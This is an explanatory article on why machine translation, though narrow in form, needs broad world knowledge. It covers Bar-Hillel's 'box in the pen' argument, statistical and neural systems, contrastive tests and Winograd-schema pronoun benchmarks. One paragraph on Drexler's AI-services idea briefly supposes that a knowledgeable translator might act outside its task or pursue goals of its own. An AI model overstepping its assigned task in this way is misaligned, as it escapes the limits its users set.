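# Machine translation as a narrow service that needs broad world knowledge

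## What makes translation look like a narrow task?

Machine translation is the use of computers to turn text in one human language (the source) into text in another (the target). Hirst recounts in *Computational Linguistics* that research on it goes back to the 1940s, and the task still has the same outward form, with a text going in and a translation coming out. The knowledge a translator needs is much harder to pin down. For example, translating "The Yerres is a French river" into French requires choosing between two words for a river. Quebec's language authority, the Office québécois de la langue française, defines a *fleuve* in its entry for the word as a watercourse that other rivers feed and that ends in the sea. A *rivière* traditionally flows into another river. The Seine is a *fleuve* because it reaches the English Channel. The Yerres joins the Seine just outside Paris, so the translation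 should be "L'Yerres est une rivière française", but the English sentence contains none of the information needed to make that choice.

Mismatches between languages are common, and most are easier to resolve than this one. *Machine Translation* (Translation Research Group, 2001) lists fifteen English sentences with the word "cut", including ones about cutting cheese, cutting in line and a cut in pay, and notes that another language is unlikely to use one word for all of them. The neighbouring words usually show which sense of "cut" is meant. In the river sentence they don't, so a translator who has never heard of the Yerres must look it up or guess.

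### Narrow in form, narrow in knowledge

A task can be narrow in its form or in the knowledge needed to do it. Translation is clearly narrow in form. Every instance, meaning each text to translate, has the same kind of input and output, and the work ends on delivery. This makes translation a bounded task, unlike managing a company, where no particular output marks the end and almost any action might be part of the job.

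World knowledge means facts about things, people, events and customs that are not part of the grammar or vocabulary of a language. For example, the fact that the Yerres flows into the Seine is world knowledge, while the distinction between a *fleuve* and a *rivière* is part of French vocabulary. The line is a little blurred because a dictionary maker can write some facts into the entries for words. *Why Computers Do Not Translate Better* (Hutchins, 1991) gives the phrase "pregnant women and children". A program will not apply "pregnant" to "children" if its dictionary allows the word only with nouns labelled "female" and "mature". But nobody could write in the facts about every river, person and custom that might appear in a text.

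Some translation systems have been narrow in both senses. Hutchins mentions Météo, whose designers built it for weather reports and nothing else, so that a small vocabulary and a few facts about weather were enough. Other users restrict the writers instead. A company may allow "replace" in its manuals only in the sense of "put back" and require "substitute" for the other sense, which removes an ambiguity before the program ever meets it. A thermostat has the opposite combination: it needs one fact, the temperature of the room, and its work never ends. A general translator is narrow in form only. The next text may be a contract, a joke or a chemistry paper, and a limit on what the system knows is also a limit on what it can translate well. (Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in the field, concluded in 1960 that computers would never have the necessary knowledge, according to Hirst.)

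This combination also matters in the debate about advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that even very capable AI could take the form of services rather than of one agent pursuing goals in the world. He defined an AI service as a system that uses limited time and resources to perform a stated task for a user. Translation was his example of a safe service, since a translator could know psychology, history and geophysics at a superhuman level and still only translate. Translation is therefore a test case for his argument, which fails on his own example if broad knowledge leads a system to act outside its task, or if training on one task can produce a system that pursues goals of its own.

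### How the systems produce a translation

In a rule-based system, people write down everything the program uses. Hutchins divides the work into analysis, transfer and generation. Analysis establishes the grammar of the source sentence and, where possible, the sense of each word. In "Prices rose quickly in the market", the words "prices", "rose" and "market" could each be a noun or a verb, but "quickly" can only be an adverb and "the" only an article, which is enough to settle the rest. Transfer replaces source words and structures with target ones. "Know" becomes French *savoir* before a clause and *connaître* before a person, and "He likes to swim" becomes German "Er schwimmt gern", where the adverb *gern* replaces the verb "likes". Generation then supplies the endings and the word order. Designers can also attach labels such as "human" to nouns, so that "eat" becomes German *essen* for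 a boy and *fressen* for a monkey. For the river sentence, somebody would have had to enter the Yerres in the dictionary as a tributary. A few experimental systems of the time consulted a separate bank of facts, but Hutchins thought a bank large enough for general use would take many researchers many years to build.

A phrase-based statistical system finds translations by counting. From a large collection of texts and their human translations, matched sentence by sentence, a program estimates which words correspond within each pair. It then collects short runs of words that line up, producing a table of phrase pairs with probabilities. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) gives counts of this type for single words. In its English–German data, "it" lined up with *es* about 33 percent of the time, with *sie* about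 8 percent and with *er* about 6 percent, and the remainder included noise such as a comma. A second component, the language model, is built from target-language text alone and rates how natural a sequence of words is. In the original formulation, the program looks for the target text t that maximizes P(s | t) × P(t), where s is the source text. The phrase table supplies the first factor and the language model the second. Such a system would tend to translate "river" by whichever French word most often matched it in the data, unless a longer phrase containing "Yerres" also appeared there.

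Neural machine translation replaces these tables with a single network, which developers train mainly on sentence pairs. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each source word or piece of a word into a list of numbers and adjusts each list according to the surrounding words. The other part, the decoder, produces the target text piece by piece. At every step it computes a probability for each item in its vocabulary, given the source and the pieces already produced. The program keeps a few of the most probable partial translations and outputs the best one at the end. During training, the program repeatedly compares these probabilities with a human translation and adjusts the network's internal weights to make the right next piece slightly more probable. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, trained the systems they tested on 42.9 million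 English–German pairs. Nobody enters facts or rules, so if such a system gets the Yerres right, something in the training pairs made *rivière* the more probable word. Müller and colleagues add that when they wrote, these systems generally translated one sentence at a time, so they could not use a fact from the previous sentence.

Large language models do not need the specialised training data. Their developers train them to predict the next piece of text in all kinds of writing, and then usually train them further to follow instructions. A user supplies the source text with a request for French, and the model continues the text with a translation. Like a neural translation system, it produces the output piece by piece, using a probability for each possible next piece. The translation system computes p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), where the source X is a separate input and the y's are the pieces of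 the translation. A typical language model computes p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where the request, the source and the translation so far all belong to one sequence. The language model also learns from text that is not a translation of anything. For example, an English or Portuguese article about the tributaries of the Seine can make *rivière* more probable after "Yerres".

### How people judge the result

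The easiest way to check a translation is to compare it with a human reference translation. BLEU, for a long time the standard measure, counts how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. A good translation that uses different words therefore loses points. Small differences in wording also barely affect the score, even when they change the meaning. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016) gives the example of an English sentence in which some timing "is uncertain". Translating this into German as *sicher* instead of *unsicher* reverses the meaning, but BLEU treats it like any other one-word difference. In a long document, using *fleuve* once in place of *rivière* would barely change the score. Instead of counting words, newer measures use a neural network trained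 to predict human ratings, though most still rely on a reference.

Human marking of errors is slower and finds more. A translator compares the output with the source, highlights each error, and notes its type and severity. The score is a weighted sum of the errors, in which a major one might count five times as much as a minor one. This takes skilled labour, so testers can usually afford it only for samples. It also depends on what the marker knows. Someone who doesn't know that the Yerres flows into another river, not the sea, will miss that *fleuve* is wrong.

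A contrastive test aims at one type of error at a time. The tester takes a correct translation, plants a single error in a copy of it, and checks which version gets the higher score from the system. One of the pairs that Sennrich built, slightly shortened, looks like this:

| English source | Correct German | German with the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| the timing is uncertain | das Timing ist unsicher | das Timing ist sicher |

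The system translates nothing during the test. It only assigns probabilities to text that it receives, and the usual score is the average log-probability per piece:

score(Y | X) = (1/|Y|) × Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here |Y| is the length of the translation Y. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct version gets the better score. The method suits neural systems, which can score any text. Sennrich points out that phrase-based systems often cannot produce the reference translation. Companies that sell access to a large language model do not always disclose the probabilities.

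Contrastive tests pick up differences that BLEU misses. Sennrich used simple rules to produce about 97,000 English–German contrastive pairs and tested three neural systems that differed in how they split words into pieces. Their BLEU scores on the 2016 test texts lay within one point of each other. But where a verb stood more than fifteen words from its subject, the systems preferred the correct verb form in 90.7, 85.2 and 82.3 percent of cases. Müller and colleagues found something similar with pronouns when they compared ordinary systems with ones that also received neighbouring sentences. The survey *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports gains of up to 20 percentage points on their pairs, with hardly any change in BLEU. Contrastive tests also work for word choice. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (2023) describes a set of 7,359 examples of ambiguous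 German words in context, in which the planted error is a translation with the wrong sense.

However, ranking two given sentences is not the same as writing one. A system may prefer the correct version to the faulty one and still produce a third sentence with the same fault. It may also prefer the faulty version but translate the sentence correctly. For "Robert Lewandowski had the best opportunities in the first half", one of the systems that Sennrich tested scored a German version with an incorrect plural verb above the human reference. The reference had an unusual word order, with the opportunities first and Lewandowski last. When the system translated the sentence itself, it used the ordinary order and made no mistake.

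Vamvas and Sennrich measured how misleading this can be by testing for errors that neural systems almost never make. In one test, they replaced a random noun in each German reference translation with *Ding* ("thing"). A small system trained to imitate a larger one preferred the version with *Ding* to the original in about 5 percent of cases, which wrongly suggests that it tends to make this error. When they built the pairs from machine translations, which are closer to what such a system would write, the figure fell to just over 1 percent. They recommend building pairs this way to predict what a system will write, and supporting any conclusion about a model's knowledge with evidence from a more natural setting.

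## Why does choosing the right word need facts about the world?

Unlike the Yerres sentence, which depends on a fact that even a good translator may have to look up, the best-known example in the field depends on one that every adult knows. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, imagined a children's story in which little John looks for his toy box and is happy to find it. The difficult sentence is "The box was in the pen".

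### Bar-Hillel's argument

"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that it has no other senses. In French, a writing pen is a *stylo*, or a *plume* in older usage, and a playpen is a *parc*, so a translator has to choose. English readers of Bar-Hillel's example think of a playpen at once, usually without noticing the choice.

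The neighbouring words are not always enough to determine what an ambiguous word means. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start research on machine translation, had suggested that anyone who sees enough of them can tell. Bar-Hillel agreed that this is true of intelligent readers, but thought it a fallacy to assume the same of a computer, which lacks the knowledge that readers bring to the words. For example, a program that picks the sense of "pen" most closely related to the words around it would translate it as *plume* in both "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen", because both sentences contain "inkstand". But an inkstand doesn't fit into a writing pen, so the second sentence must be about a playpen.

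According to Bar-Hillel, relative size settles the choice. A toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen but small enough to fit in a playpen. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, adds that the reader must also reason from these sizes, using the rule that a thing is normally smaller than whatever contains it. The conclusion holds only in ordinary circumstances, since in a fairy tale the box might be in a writing pen.

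Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why one couldn't simply give the machine this knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". The facts that people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all. Bar-Hillel could imagine a machine making the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

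The pen example is good evidence that translation needs facts about the world, or at least something that serves the same purpose. The chairs are weaker evidence that no machine could ever have those facts. If people manage with a limited stock of facts and the ability to draw inferences, a machine would not need an infinite encyclopedia either. Nobody in 1960 knew how to build such a machine, but that doesn't prove it was impossible.

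Bar-Hillel's wording is inconsistent about whether this limit is permanent. He wrote that no "existing or imaginable" program could choose the right sense of "pen", but also that fully automatic translation of high quality was out of reach for "the foreseeable future". Macklovitch therefore finds a narrow and a broad argument in the text. The narrow argument is that if even a few sentences pose this problem, a person has to check the output, so the process is no longer fully automatic. This holds however common those sentences are, and Bar-Hillel said he did not know how common they were. The broad argument is that machines will never match the quality of qualified human translators, which Bar-Hillel stated openly in 1962.

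### How much knowledge is enough?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, also thought that translation required a program with human knowledge. He concluded that researchers now knew what they had to build. Wilks (1979), in *Machine Translation and Artificial Intelligence*, took a position between the two. He accepted that a translation program needs knowledge, but thought that a modest amount of very general knowledge would help a great deal.

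Wilks's program interprets "The box was in the pen" without using size, by relying on dictionary entries that describe what normally goes with each word. A playpen normally contains children, and a writing pen normally contains liquid. Other entries class children and boxes as physical objects and liquids as substances. The program tries both senses of "pen" and keeps the one that satisfies more of these preferences. It chooses the playpen because a box, like a child, is a physical object and not a substance. An inkstand is also a physical object, so the method gets "The inkstand was in the pen" right too. Wilks preferred this to giving every object a size on a scale from 1 to 10, which he considered an ad hoc fix. The program can also accept a sentence that violates a preference. The entry for "drink" calls for a living subject, but the program still accepts "My car drinks gasoline" because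 nothing in the sentence fits better.

However, the method replaces one fact with another that happens to give the same answer. A spring is also a physical object, so the same preferences would lead the system to read "pen" as a playpen in a sentence about the spring in a ballpoint. Someone could add an entry for springs, and then one for ink cartridges, but Bar-Hillel had warned against procedures that work for one sentence and fail on the next. Wilks showed that the pen sentence needs less knowledge than Bar-Hillel thought, but not that a small stock of general preferences would be enough for most texts.

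Wilks also argued against those who wanted to give programs much more knowledge. Minsky had proposed "frames", structured descriptions of typical situations. A restaurant frame would list the usual steps of going in, ordering, eating and leaving. With this frame, a program could tell that "John ordered an omelette" is about asking for food, and translate the verb into German as *bestellen* instead of *befehlen*, which is for giving commands. Wilks replied with a story about an invented coming-of-age ceremony. In one version, a boy's mother touches his arm during the ceremony, and the crowd draws back in horror. In another, she drops an object with an unfamiliar name instead. Readers of either version understand that she has done something wrong, although they know nothing about the ceremony. They only need the general rule that people show alarm when somebody behaves badly. Wilks thought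 Bar-Hillel was "surely right" that it is impossible to represent everything people know.

### When the same words group in two ways

Facts can also determine which words in a sentence belong together. In 1962, Bar-Hillel gave the example "slow neutrons and protons", where "slow" may describe the neutrons alone or both kinds of particle. The phrase has the same structure as "pregnant women and children", but dictionary labels help less here because protons can be slow too. In a text about nuclear reactors, a physicist would probably take "slow" to describe only the neutrons, since slow neutrons are the ones that readily split uranium.

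Whether a translator needs to know this depends on the target language:

| Meaning | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Only the neutrons are slow | des neutrons lents et des protons | langsame Neutronen und Protonen |
| Both are slow | des neutrons et des protons lents | langsame Neutronen und Protonen |

French adjectives of this type follow the noun, so the translator has to decide where to put *lents*. (The second French version is not entirely clear either, and a careful writer might repeat the adjective.) German puts the adjective first, as English does, so the translation can keep the ambiguity of the source, and a translator could get the phrase right without understanding it. Similarly, Bar-Hillel noted that "pen" would cause no difficulty in a language with one word for both senses, though he thought such a language very unlikely.

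Wilks thought his system could deal with the neutrons if its dictionary marked only them as likely to be slow. If Bar-Hillel called this ad hoc, Wilks would ask how he knew that people don't store the information in just this way. He also discussed "He paddled down the river in a canoe". Grammar alone allows the reading in which the river is inside the canoe, because "He paddled down the river in an unexplored province of Brazil" has the same structure. One could treat the information that canoes go in rivers as part of the meaning of "canoe" or as a fact about the world. Wilks saw no clear philosophical difference between these views, though he thought they lead people to write different programs.

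### Can word patterns stand in for facts?

A program may not need a fact if patterns in its data lead to the same choice. Suppose that in a collection of translations, "pen" is mostly translated as *parc* in the phrase "in the pen" and as *stylo* in "with a pen". A phrase-based system would then tend to translate "pen" correctly in the example of John's toy box, without any information about the sizes of objects. Bar-Hillel once hoped for something similar. Macklovitch quotes him as saying that computers might partly make up for their lack of knowledge by exploiting the redundancy of texts better than human readers do. By 1962, Bar-Hillel had concluded that this could not lead to high-quality automatic translation.

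One of Bar-Hillel's reasons was that choosing translations by frequency causes errors that are hard to notice. A certain Russian word may have the same English translation in almost every chemistry paper. In the rare paper where it means something else, the program will still use the common translation, and the result may read so well that a human editor has no reason to suspect it. He also warned against judging progress by the number of possibilities that a program eliminates. Suppose that a 20-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible combinations of word meanings. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three possible translations, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain. Although the program has eliminated nearly all the combinations, Bar-Hillel expected the last few words to take far more effort than the others.

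The first large statistical system, built at IBM, did better than its critics expected. Wilks (1994), in *Stone Soup and the French Room*, acknowledged this but noted that it had not equalled SYSTRAN, an established commercial system, and that IBM was now adding linguistic information it had originally hoped to do without. Macklovitch was harsher. He thought that machine translation had at most 5 percent of the world market and succeeded only with very restricted texts or with users who accepted lower quality. Programs that really reasoned about the world existed only as small demonstrations. This is good evidence that Bar-Hillel was right about the following 35 years, but it is little help in judging whether he was right about every imaginable program.

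Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, agreed that a complete database of world knowledge was unattainable, but he thought an incomplete one could still be useful, and his group was building systems on that basis. He was less sure how far methods without such a database could go. The best chess programs of the time knew little about strategy, yet they consistently beat programs built on AI methods and held their own against grandmasters, and he thought translation might turn out the same way. On balance, he expected statistical methods to run into trouble with the open-endedness of language and the shortage of translated texts to learn from. Large language models largely avoid the shortage because they also learn from untranslated text.

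### Putting common sense to the test

Sixty years after Bar-Hillel's paper, *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured how well neural systems handle sentences of this kind. Linguists and translators wrote 1,200 triples for the test, each with a Chinese sentence, a correct English translation and an incorrect one. The triples come in pairs whose Chinese sentences contain the same ambiguity but need opposite readings. Each incorrect translation uses the reading that is correct for the other sentence in the pair.

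There are three kinds of ambiguity. In the first, a single word has two meanings. For example, *gongguan* means an attack when troops do it to an enemy's building, and research when it leads to the solution of a technical problem. In the second, the words can group in two ways, and common sense is enough to decide. The Chinese words for "repair" and "table", followed by the particle *de* and the word for "legs", mean "repair the legs of the table". If the last word is "hammer" instead, the phrase means "the hammer that repairs the table". In the third, the words can also group in two ways, but the reader needs more context. For example, one clause can mean either that China gave aid or that China received it, and the reader must know which country the earthquake hit to decide.

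He and colleagues trained two systems on about 9 million sentence pairs and used the triples as a contrastive test. The better system, a Transformer (by then the standard type of network for translation), was 60.1 percent accurate and the older one 55.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The Transformer's consistency, the share of pairs in which it was right about both sentences or wrong about both, was 31 percent.

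Consistency is stricter because it exposes a system that always prefers the same reading. Suppose that a system translates *gongguan* as "attack" every time. It will be right about one sentence in the pair and wrong about the other, giving it an accuracy of 50 percent and a consistency of zero. But a system that got everything wrong would be perfectly consistent, so the number is useful only together with accuracy. Each inconsistent pair contributes one correct answer out of two, which makes it possible to work out how often the system got both right:

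both right = accuracy − (1 − consistency) / 2

For the Transformer this is 0.601 − 0.345, or about 26 percent. The last column below shows the same difference for each kind of ambiguity.

| Ambiguity | Pairs | Accuracy | Consistency | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense | 200 | 56.5% | 26% | about 20% |
| Grouping, common sense enough | 225 | 65.6% | 39% | about 35% |
| Grouping, context needed | 175 | 57.1% | 27% | about 21% |
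| All | 600 | 60.1% | 31% | about 26% |

Tossing a coin for every sentence would get both right 25 percent of the time, so the Transformer did hardly better than chance by this measure. Its choices weren't random, though. Coin tosses would be consistent in half of the pairs, but the Transformer was consistent in only 31 percent, which suggests that it often gave the same reading whatever the sentence was about. Accuracy was still rising when He and colleagues ran out of training data, so these results do not show a limit of the method.

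Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation*, tested whether learning from untranslated text would help. They compared an ordinary system with one that started from mBART, a network already trained on large amounts of text in many languages. Both then learned from the same 9 million sentence pairs. Two bilingual experts judged the systems' own translations, so the test measured how well the systems translate rather than how well they rank translations. The ordinary system handled the ambiguity correctly in 64.0 percent of cases and the pretrained one in 67.8 percent, although their BLEU scores on news were almost the same, at 25.9 and 26.2. In one sentence, the Chinese verb *bei* could mean "carry" or "recite". The ordinary system wrote that schools require students to recite school bags, while the pretrained one correctly chose "carry".

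More data was not enough by itself. Liu and colleagues also gave the ordinary system extra sentence pairs in which one sentence was a machine translation of the other. This raised its BLEU score but lowered its accuracy on the ambiguous sentences. They suspect that errors in these translations caused the drop in accuracy.

### Results for language models

*CRoW* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that tests common sense within practical language tasks, including translation. Its Chinese–English material comes from He and colleagues, and its other language pairs test pronouns. A language model receives a source sentence and a translation and has to say whether the translation is valid. The F1 score in the table combines the rates of correct and missed judgements and is close to ordinary accuracy here. The stricter score counts a source sentence only if the model accepts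 its correct translation and rejects its incorrect one.

| | F1 | Both judgements right |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 49.5 | 25.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.6 | 38.7% |
| GPT-4 | 75.9 | 57.9% |
| GPT-4, reasoning in writing first | 71.6 | 52.2% |
| Human experts, on a sample of 100 | 87.9 | 78.0% |

GPT-4 did far better than chance, though nobody had given it the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought necessary. This is strong evidence against his claim that no program could do it. GPT-4 scored well below the experts, but it dates from 2023, and newer models would probably score higher. It did worse when it reasoned in writing, but that may not be true in general. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such reasoning helps with translations that depend on context.

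Missing facts may not have been GPT-4's main problem. When Ismayilzada and colleagues added the relevant piece of common sense to the prompt, GPT-4's average across all the benchmark's tasks, most of which don't involve translation, rose only from 72.7 to 74.5. A model can be given a fact and still not apply it, which is close to Bar-Hillel's worry about making the right inference at the right time.

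DiBiMT tests whether a system chooses the right sense of an ambiguous word in its own translations. It has about 600 English examples, each with an ambiguous word, for translation into Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese. Each example comes with lists of good and bad translations of that word. *Code-Switching with Word Senses for Pretraining in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) explains that accuracy is the number of good translations divided by the total of good and bad ones. Outputs that match neither list do not count, so a system that leaves out the difficult word is not penalised. The neural systems the paper compares did very badly with verbs. In Italian, an ordinary pretrained system had an accuracy of 15.34 percent, and training it with information about word senses raised this only to 17.65 percent.

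Language models have an advantage on at least some of these sentences. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which DeepL, a commercial translation service, mistranslates the ambiguous word, while the language model BLOOMZ translates it correctly after seeing one sample translation. A single example is weak evidence about the overall difference. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tests cases where different pieces of knowledge about a word conflict. The scores depend heavily on the context that accompanies the sentence. DeepSeek-LLM-67B, for example, scored 38.7 in one type of context and 87.1 in another.

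### What a correct translation proves

A system that gets the pen sentence right may have learned something about the sizes of boxes and pens, or only that "toy" and "playpen" tend to occur together. According to He and colleagues, such word associations were enough for many of the sentences that need no further context. A system that often sees "leg" near "table" can choose "repair the legs of the table" without knowing anything about furniture. This may be why the Transformer did best on that set of sentences. Associations can also cause mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Emelin and others, who attribute wrong word senses partly to biases in the training data.

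Another weakness of ranking tests is that a model can sometimes pick the right translation without seeing the source sentence. According to He and colleagues, 1,124 of their 1,200 cases can be decided from the two English translations alone, because one of them makes no sense. BERT-large, a language model that never saw the Chinese, picked the right one in 71.2 percent of these cases. It must have learned something about what is plausible in English, but the result doesn't show that it could work out what a Chinese sentence meant.

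Paired sentences are more informative, especially when they share almost all their words. The two inkstand sentences contain the same words, so a method that relies only on which words occur together must give "pen" the same sense in both. Similarly, exchanging Japan for China in the earthquake sentences reverses who receives the aid. A tester should give credit only when the system gets both sentences right. The strict score in CRoW instead compares two translations of one source sentence. A model that accepts every translation fails this test, but one that always chooses "attack" could still get full credit for the sentences in which *gongguan* means an attack.

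Unfamiliar sentences also help. Researchers have discussed John's toy box so often that a large language model was almost certainly trained on the example and its explanation, so a correct translation now proves very little. "The cello was in the pen" would be a better test. A tester could also change the relevant fact but keep the final sentence. If John's box is smaller than a grain of rice and he has just unscrewed the thing he writes with, "pen" in "The box was in the pen" should be translated as *stylo*. A system that has only learned to associate toy boxes with playpens will still produce *parc*.

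## How does translating a pronoun become a reasoning problem?

Bar-Hillel's example depends on a noun with two senses. Pronouns can be just as hard to translate because many languages give their nouns grammatical genders. Every French noun is masculine or feminine, and a pronoun has to match the gender of the noun it stands for, its antecedent. English uses "it" for almost any object, while French uses *il* for a masculine noun and *elle* for a feminine one. If the previous sentence calls the Yerres a *rivière*, "It is beautiful" becomes "Elle est belle". A translator who has wrongly written *fleuve* would continue with "Il est beau".

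Translating a pronoun is easy when a text mentions only one object. When it mentions two objects with different grammatical genders, the translator has to work out which one the writer meant.

### The trophy and the suitcase

The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", along with a variant that ends in "small". *Trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine, so the two sentences need different pronouns:

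| English ending | French translation |
|---|---|
| because it is too big | Le trophée ne rentre pas dans la valise parce qu'**il** est trop grand |
| because it is too small | Le trophée ne rentre pas dans la valise parce qu'**elle** est trop petite |

English grammar allows "it" to mean either object in both sentences. Readers choose through a series of inferences that they rarely notice:

1. "Fit in" means that the trophy would go inside the suitcase, which makes the suitcase the container.
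2. A thing fits in a container only if it is smaller than the space inside.
3. "Because" introduces the reason for the failure, so "it" must be an object whose size would keep the trophy out.
4. A big trophy would cause this problem, while a big suitcase would help. "Too big" therefore describes the trophy, and the pronoun is *il*.
5. With "small", the opposite is true. A small suitcase would cause the problem and a small trophy would help, so the pronoun is *elle*.

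The same fact about sizes identifies the playpen in the story of John's toy box, but here the reader must also combine it with the meaning of "because". The choice of pronoun also depends on the French nouns. If the trophy is a cup, the translator may call it a *coupe*, which is feminine like *valise*. The pronoun is then *elle* in both sentences, and the French reader, rather than the translator, has to make the inference.

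### From the councilmen to Winograd schemas

The idea goes back to Terry Winograd. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, compared two sentences in which city councilmen refuse to give some women a permit for a demonstration. In one sentence the reason is that "they feared violence", and in the other that "they advocated revolution". "They" means the councilmen in the first and the women in the second. French uses *ils* for the councilmen and *elles* for the women, so a translation program that picks the wrong pronoun changes the meaning. Winograd concluded that the program would need to know that councilmen usually support law and order and are unlikely to be revolutionaries, and would have to reason from this.

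Later versions of the example usually have "demonstrators" instead of "women". According to *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016), Winograd made this change himself in 1972. The new word made the intended reading clearer but removed the translation problem. The usual French word for demonstrators, *manifestants*, is masculine, like the word for councilmen, so "they" becomes *ils* in both sentences.

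In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed collecting pairs like Winograd's to test AI programs. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a web page about the test, says it is appealing because each answer is a choice between two options, and anyone can see that a program with the wrong answer has misunderstood something. Davis defines a Winograd schema as a pair of sentences that differ only in one word or a few consecutive words. Each sentence contains a pronoun with at least two grammatically possible antecedents. People reliably agree on the right antecedent, which changes from one sentence to the other.

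Simple methods such as word association must also fail. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" and the same sentence ending in "carcinogenic" do not qualify, because pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic. Preferences like the ones in Wilks's dictionary would be enough to resolve "they". Those preferences would not help with the trophy and the suitcase, since either can be large or small.

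Davis found that 33 of the 144 schemas in a published collection could become translation tests if groups of men and women replaced the individuals. In one of his examples, Fred and George knock at Jane and Susan's apartment. The French for "they" is *elles* (the women) in "they did not answer" and *ils* (the men) in "they did not get an answer". German poses a similar problem because *ihre* can mean "her" or "their". In another of his examples, Marie comes across some abandoned kittens in a cellar. The next sentence, "Ihre Mutter war gestorben", can mean that her mother or their mother had died. This is presumably the kittens' mother, so the translation is "their mother". If the mother is displeased (*unzufrieden*) instead, she is probably Marie's.

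### How translation systems handled the schemas

In 2016, translation programs failed even on much easier sentences. Davis gave three of them "The girls sang a song and they danced", where "they" can only mean the girls, and all three translated it as the masculine *ils*. This form is probably much more common in French text than the feminine *elles* because it also covers mixed groups, so a program that always chooses it will usually be right.

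Davis (2020), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation: Some Examples*, tested Google Translate and DeepL on 37 pairs of English sentences that require a choice of pronoun in French. Google Translate got both sentences right in three pairs and DeepL in four. Google Translate used the same pronoun twice in 33 pairs and DeepL in 32, so one sentence in each of those pairs was wrong. Both programs used *il* for the trophy and again for the suitcase.

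*Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) notes that researchers solved the original English challenge by training language models further on related data, without much progress in commonsense reasoning. In response, other researchers built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 problems collected from many contributors.

Emelin and Sennrich (2021) turned part of WinoGrande into a contrastive test called *Wino-X*. They selected sentences about physical objects and paired each with two translations whose pronouns agreed with different antecedents. This produced 3,774 examples for German, 2,988 for French and 2,238 for Russian. They tested three neural systems per language, including versions of mBART also trained on untranslated text.

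All nine systems were between 49.6 and 51.1 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Bilingual people averaged 84 to 88 percent on samples of 100 examples. Some of the human errors may come from the test, because Emelin and Sennrich produced the translations with Google Translate and an automatic grammar tool.

They also looked for the cause of the failure and found that many of the systems preferred one gender regardless of the sentence. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, this preference was 0.27 to 0.37 for German and 0.31 to 0.48 for Russian, but only 0.05 for two of the French systems. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that the systems were more likely to make a noun wrongly masculine than wrongly feminine, even when it named an object.

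Emelin and Sennrich then measured how much the deciding word, such as "big" or "small", affected the choice:

effect = P(correct pronoun | whole sentence) − P(correct pronoun | sentence without the deciding word)

A system that follows the reasoning should depend heavily on this word. In most cases its effect was only slightly larger than that of other words, and for some systems the difference was not statistically significant. Further training on balanced examples reduced the gender bias by more than 70 percent in German and Russian. Accuracy improved by 3.2 percent at most, since a system without this bias still has to work out which object is too big.

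These results are for neural translation systems from 2021 and earlier, but GPT-4 later did much better than chance on CRoW, which includes pronoun tests.

### What an earlier sentence can settle

Many pronouns take very little reasoning to translate, but their antecedent is in another sentence. A German translator can't tell from "It could get tangled in your hair" alone whether to use *er*, *sie* or *es*. If the previous sentence mentions a bat, the right pronoun is *sie*, because *Fledermaus* is feminine.

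Müller and colleagues took this example from film subtitles for their test set, ContraPro. It contains 12,000 English sentences with "it", divided equally among the three German pronouns. In 7,075 cases the antecedent is in the preceding sentence, in 2,400 it is in the same sentence, and in the rest it is further back. The test is contrastive and pairs each correct translation with two wrong ones, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The table compares an ordinary system with the best one that also received the preceding sentence.

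| Accuracy | One sentence | With the preceding sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 44% | 60% |
| Correct pronoun is *es* | 85% | 87% |
| Correct pronoun is *er* | 17% | 45% |
| Correct pronoun is *sie* | 31% | 48% |
| Antecedent in the same sentence | 57% | 65% |
| Antecedent in the preceding sentence | 38% | 58% |

Without context, the system mostly used *es*, the most common translation in its training data. The added sentence helped most when it contained the antecedent. The best system received this sentence in both English and German. A similar system that received only the English reached 47 percent, probably because the gender belongs to the German noun and the English word "bat" does not show it.

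A longer input helps here because the missing information is in the text. It would not help with the trophy, since both possible antecedents are already in the sentence and the missing fact is about containers. The writer could mention earlier that the suitcase is tiny, but writers seldom explain what their readers already know. For some pronouns, such as one that could refer to either a bat or a net in the previous sentence, a system needs the earlier text to find the possible antecedents and world knowledge to choose between them.

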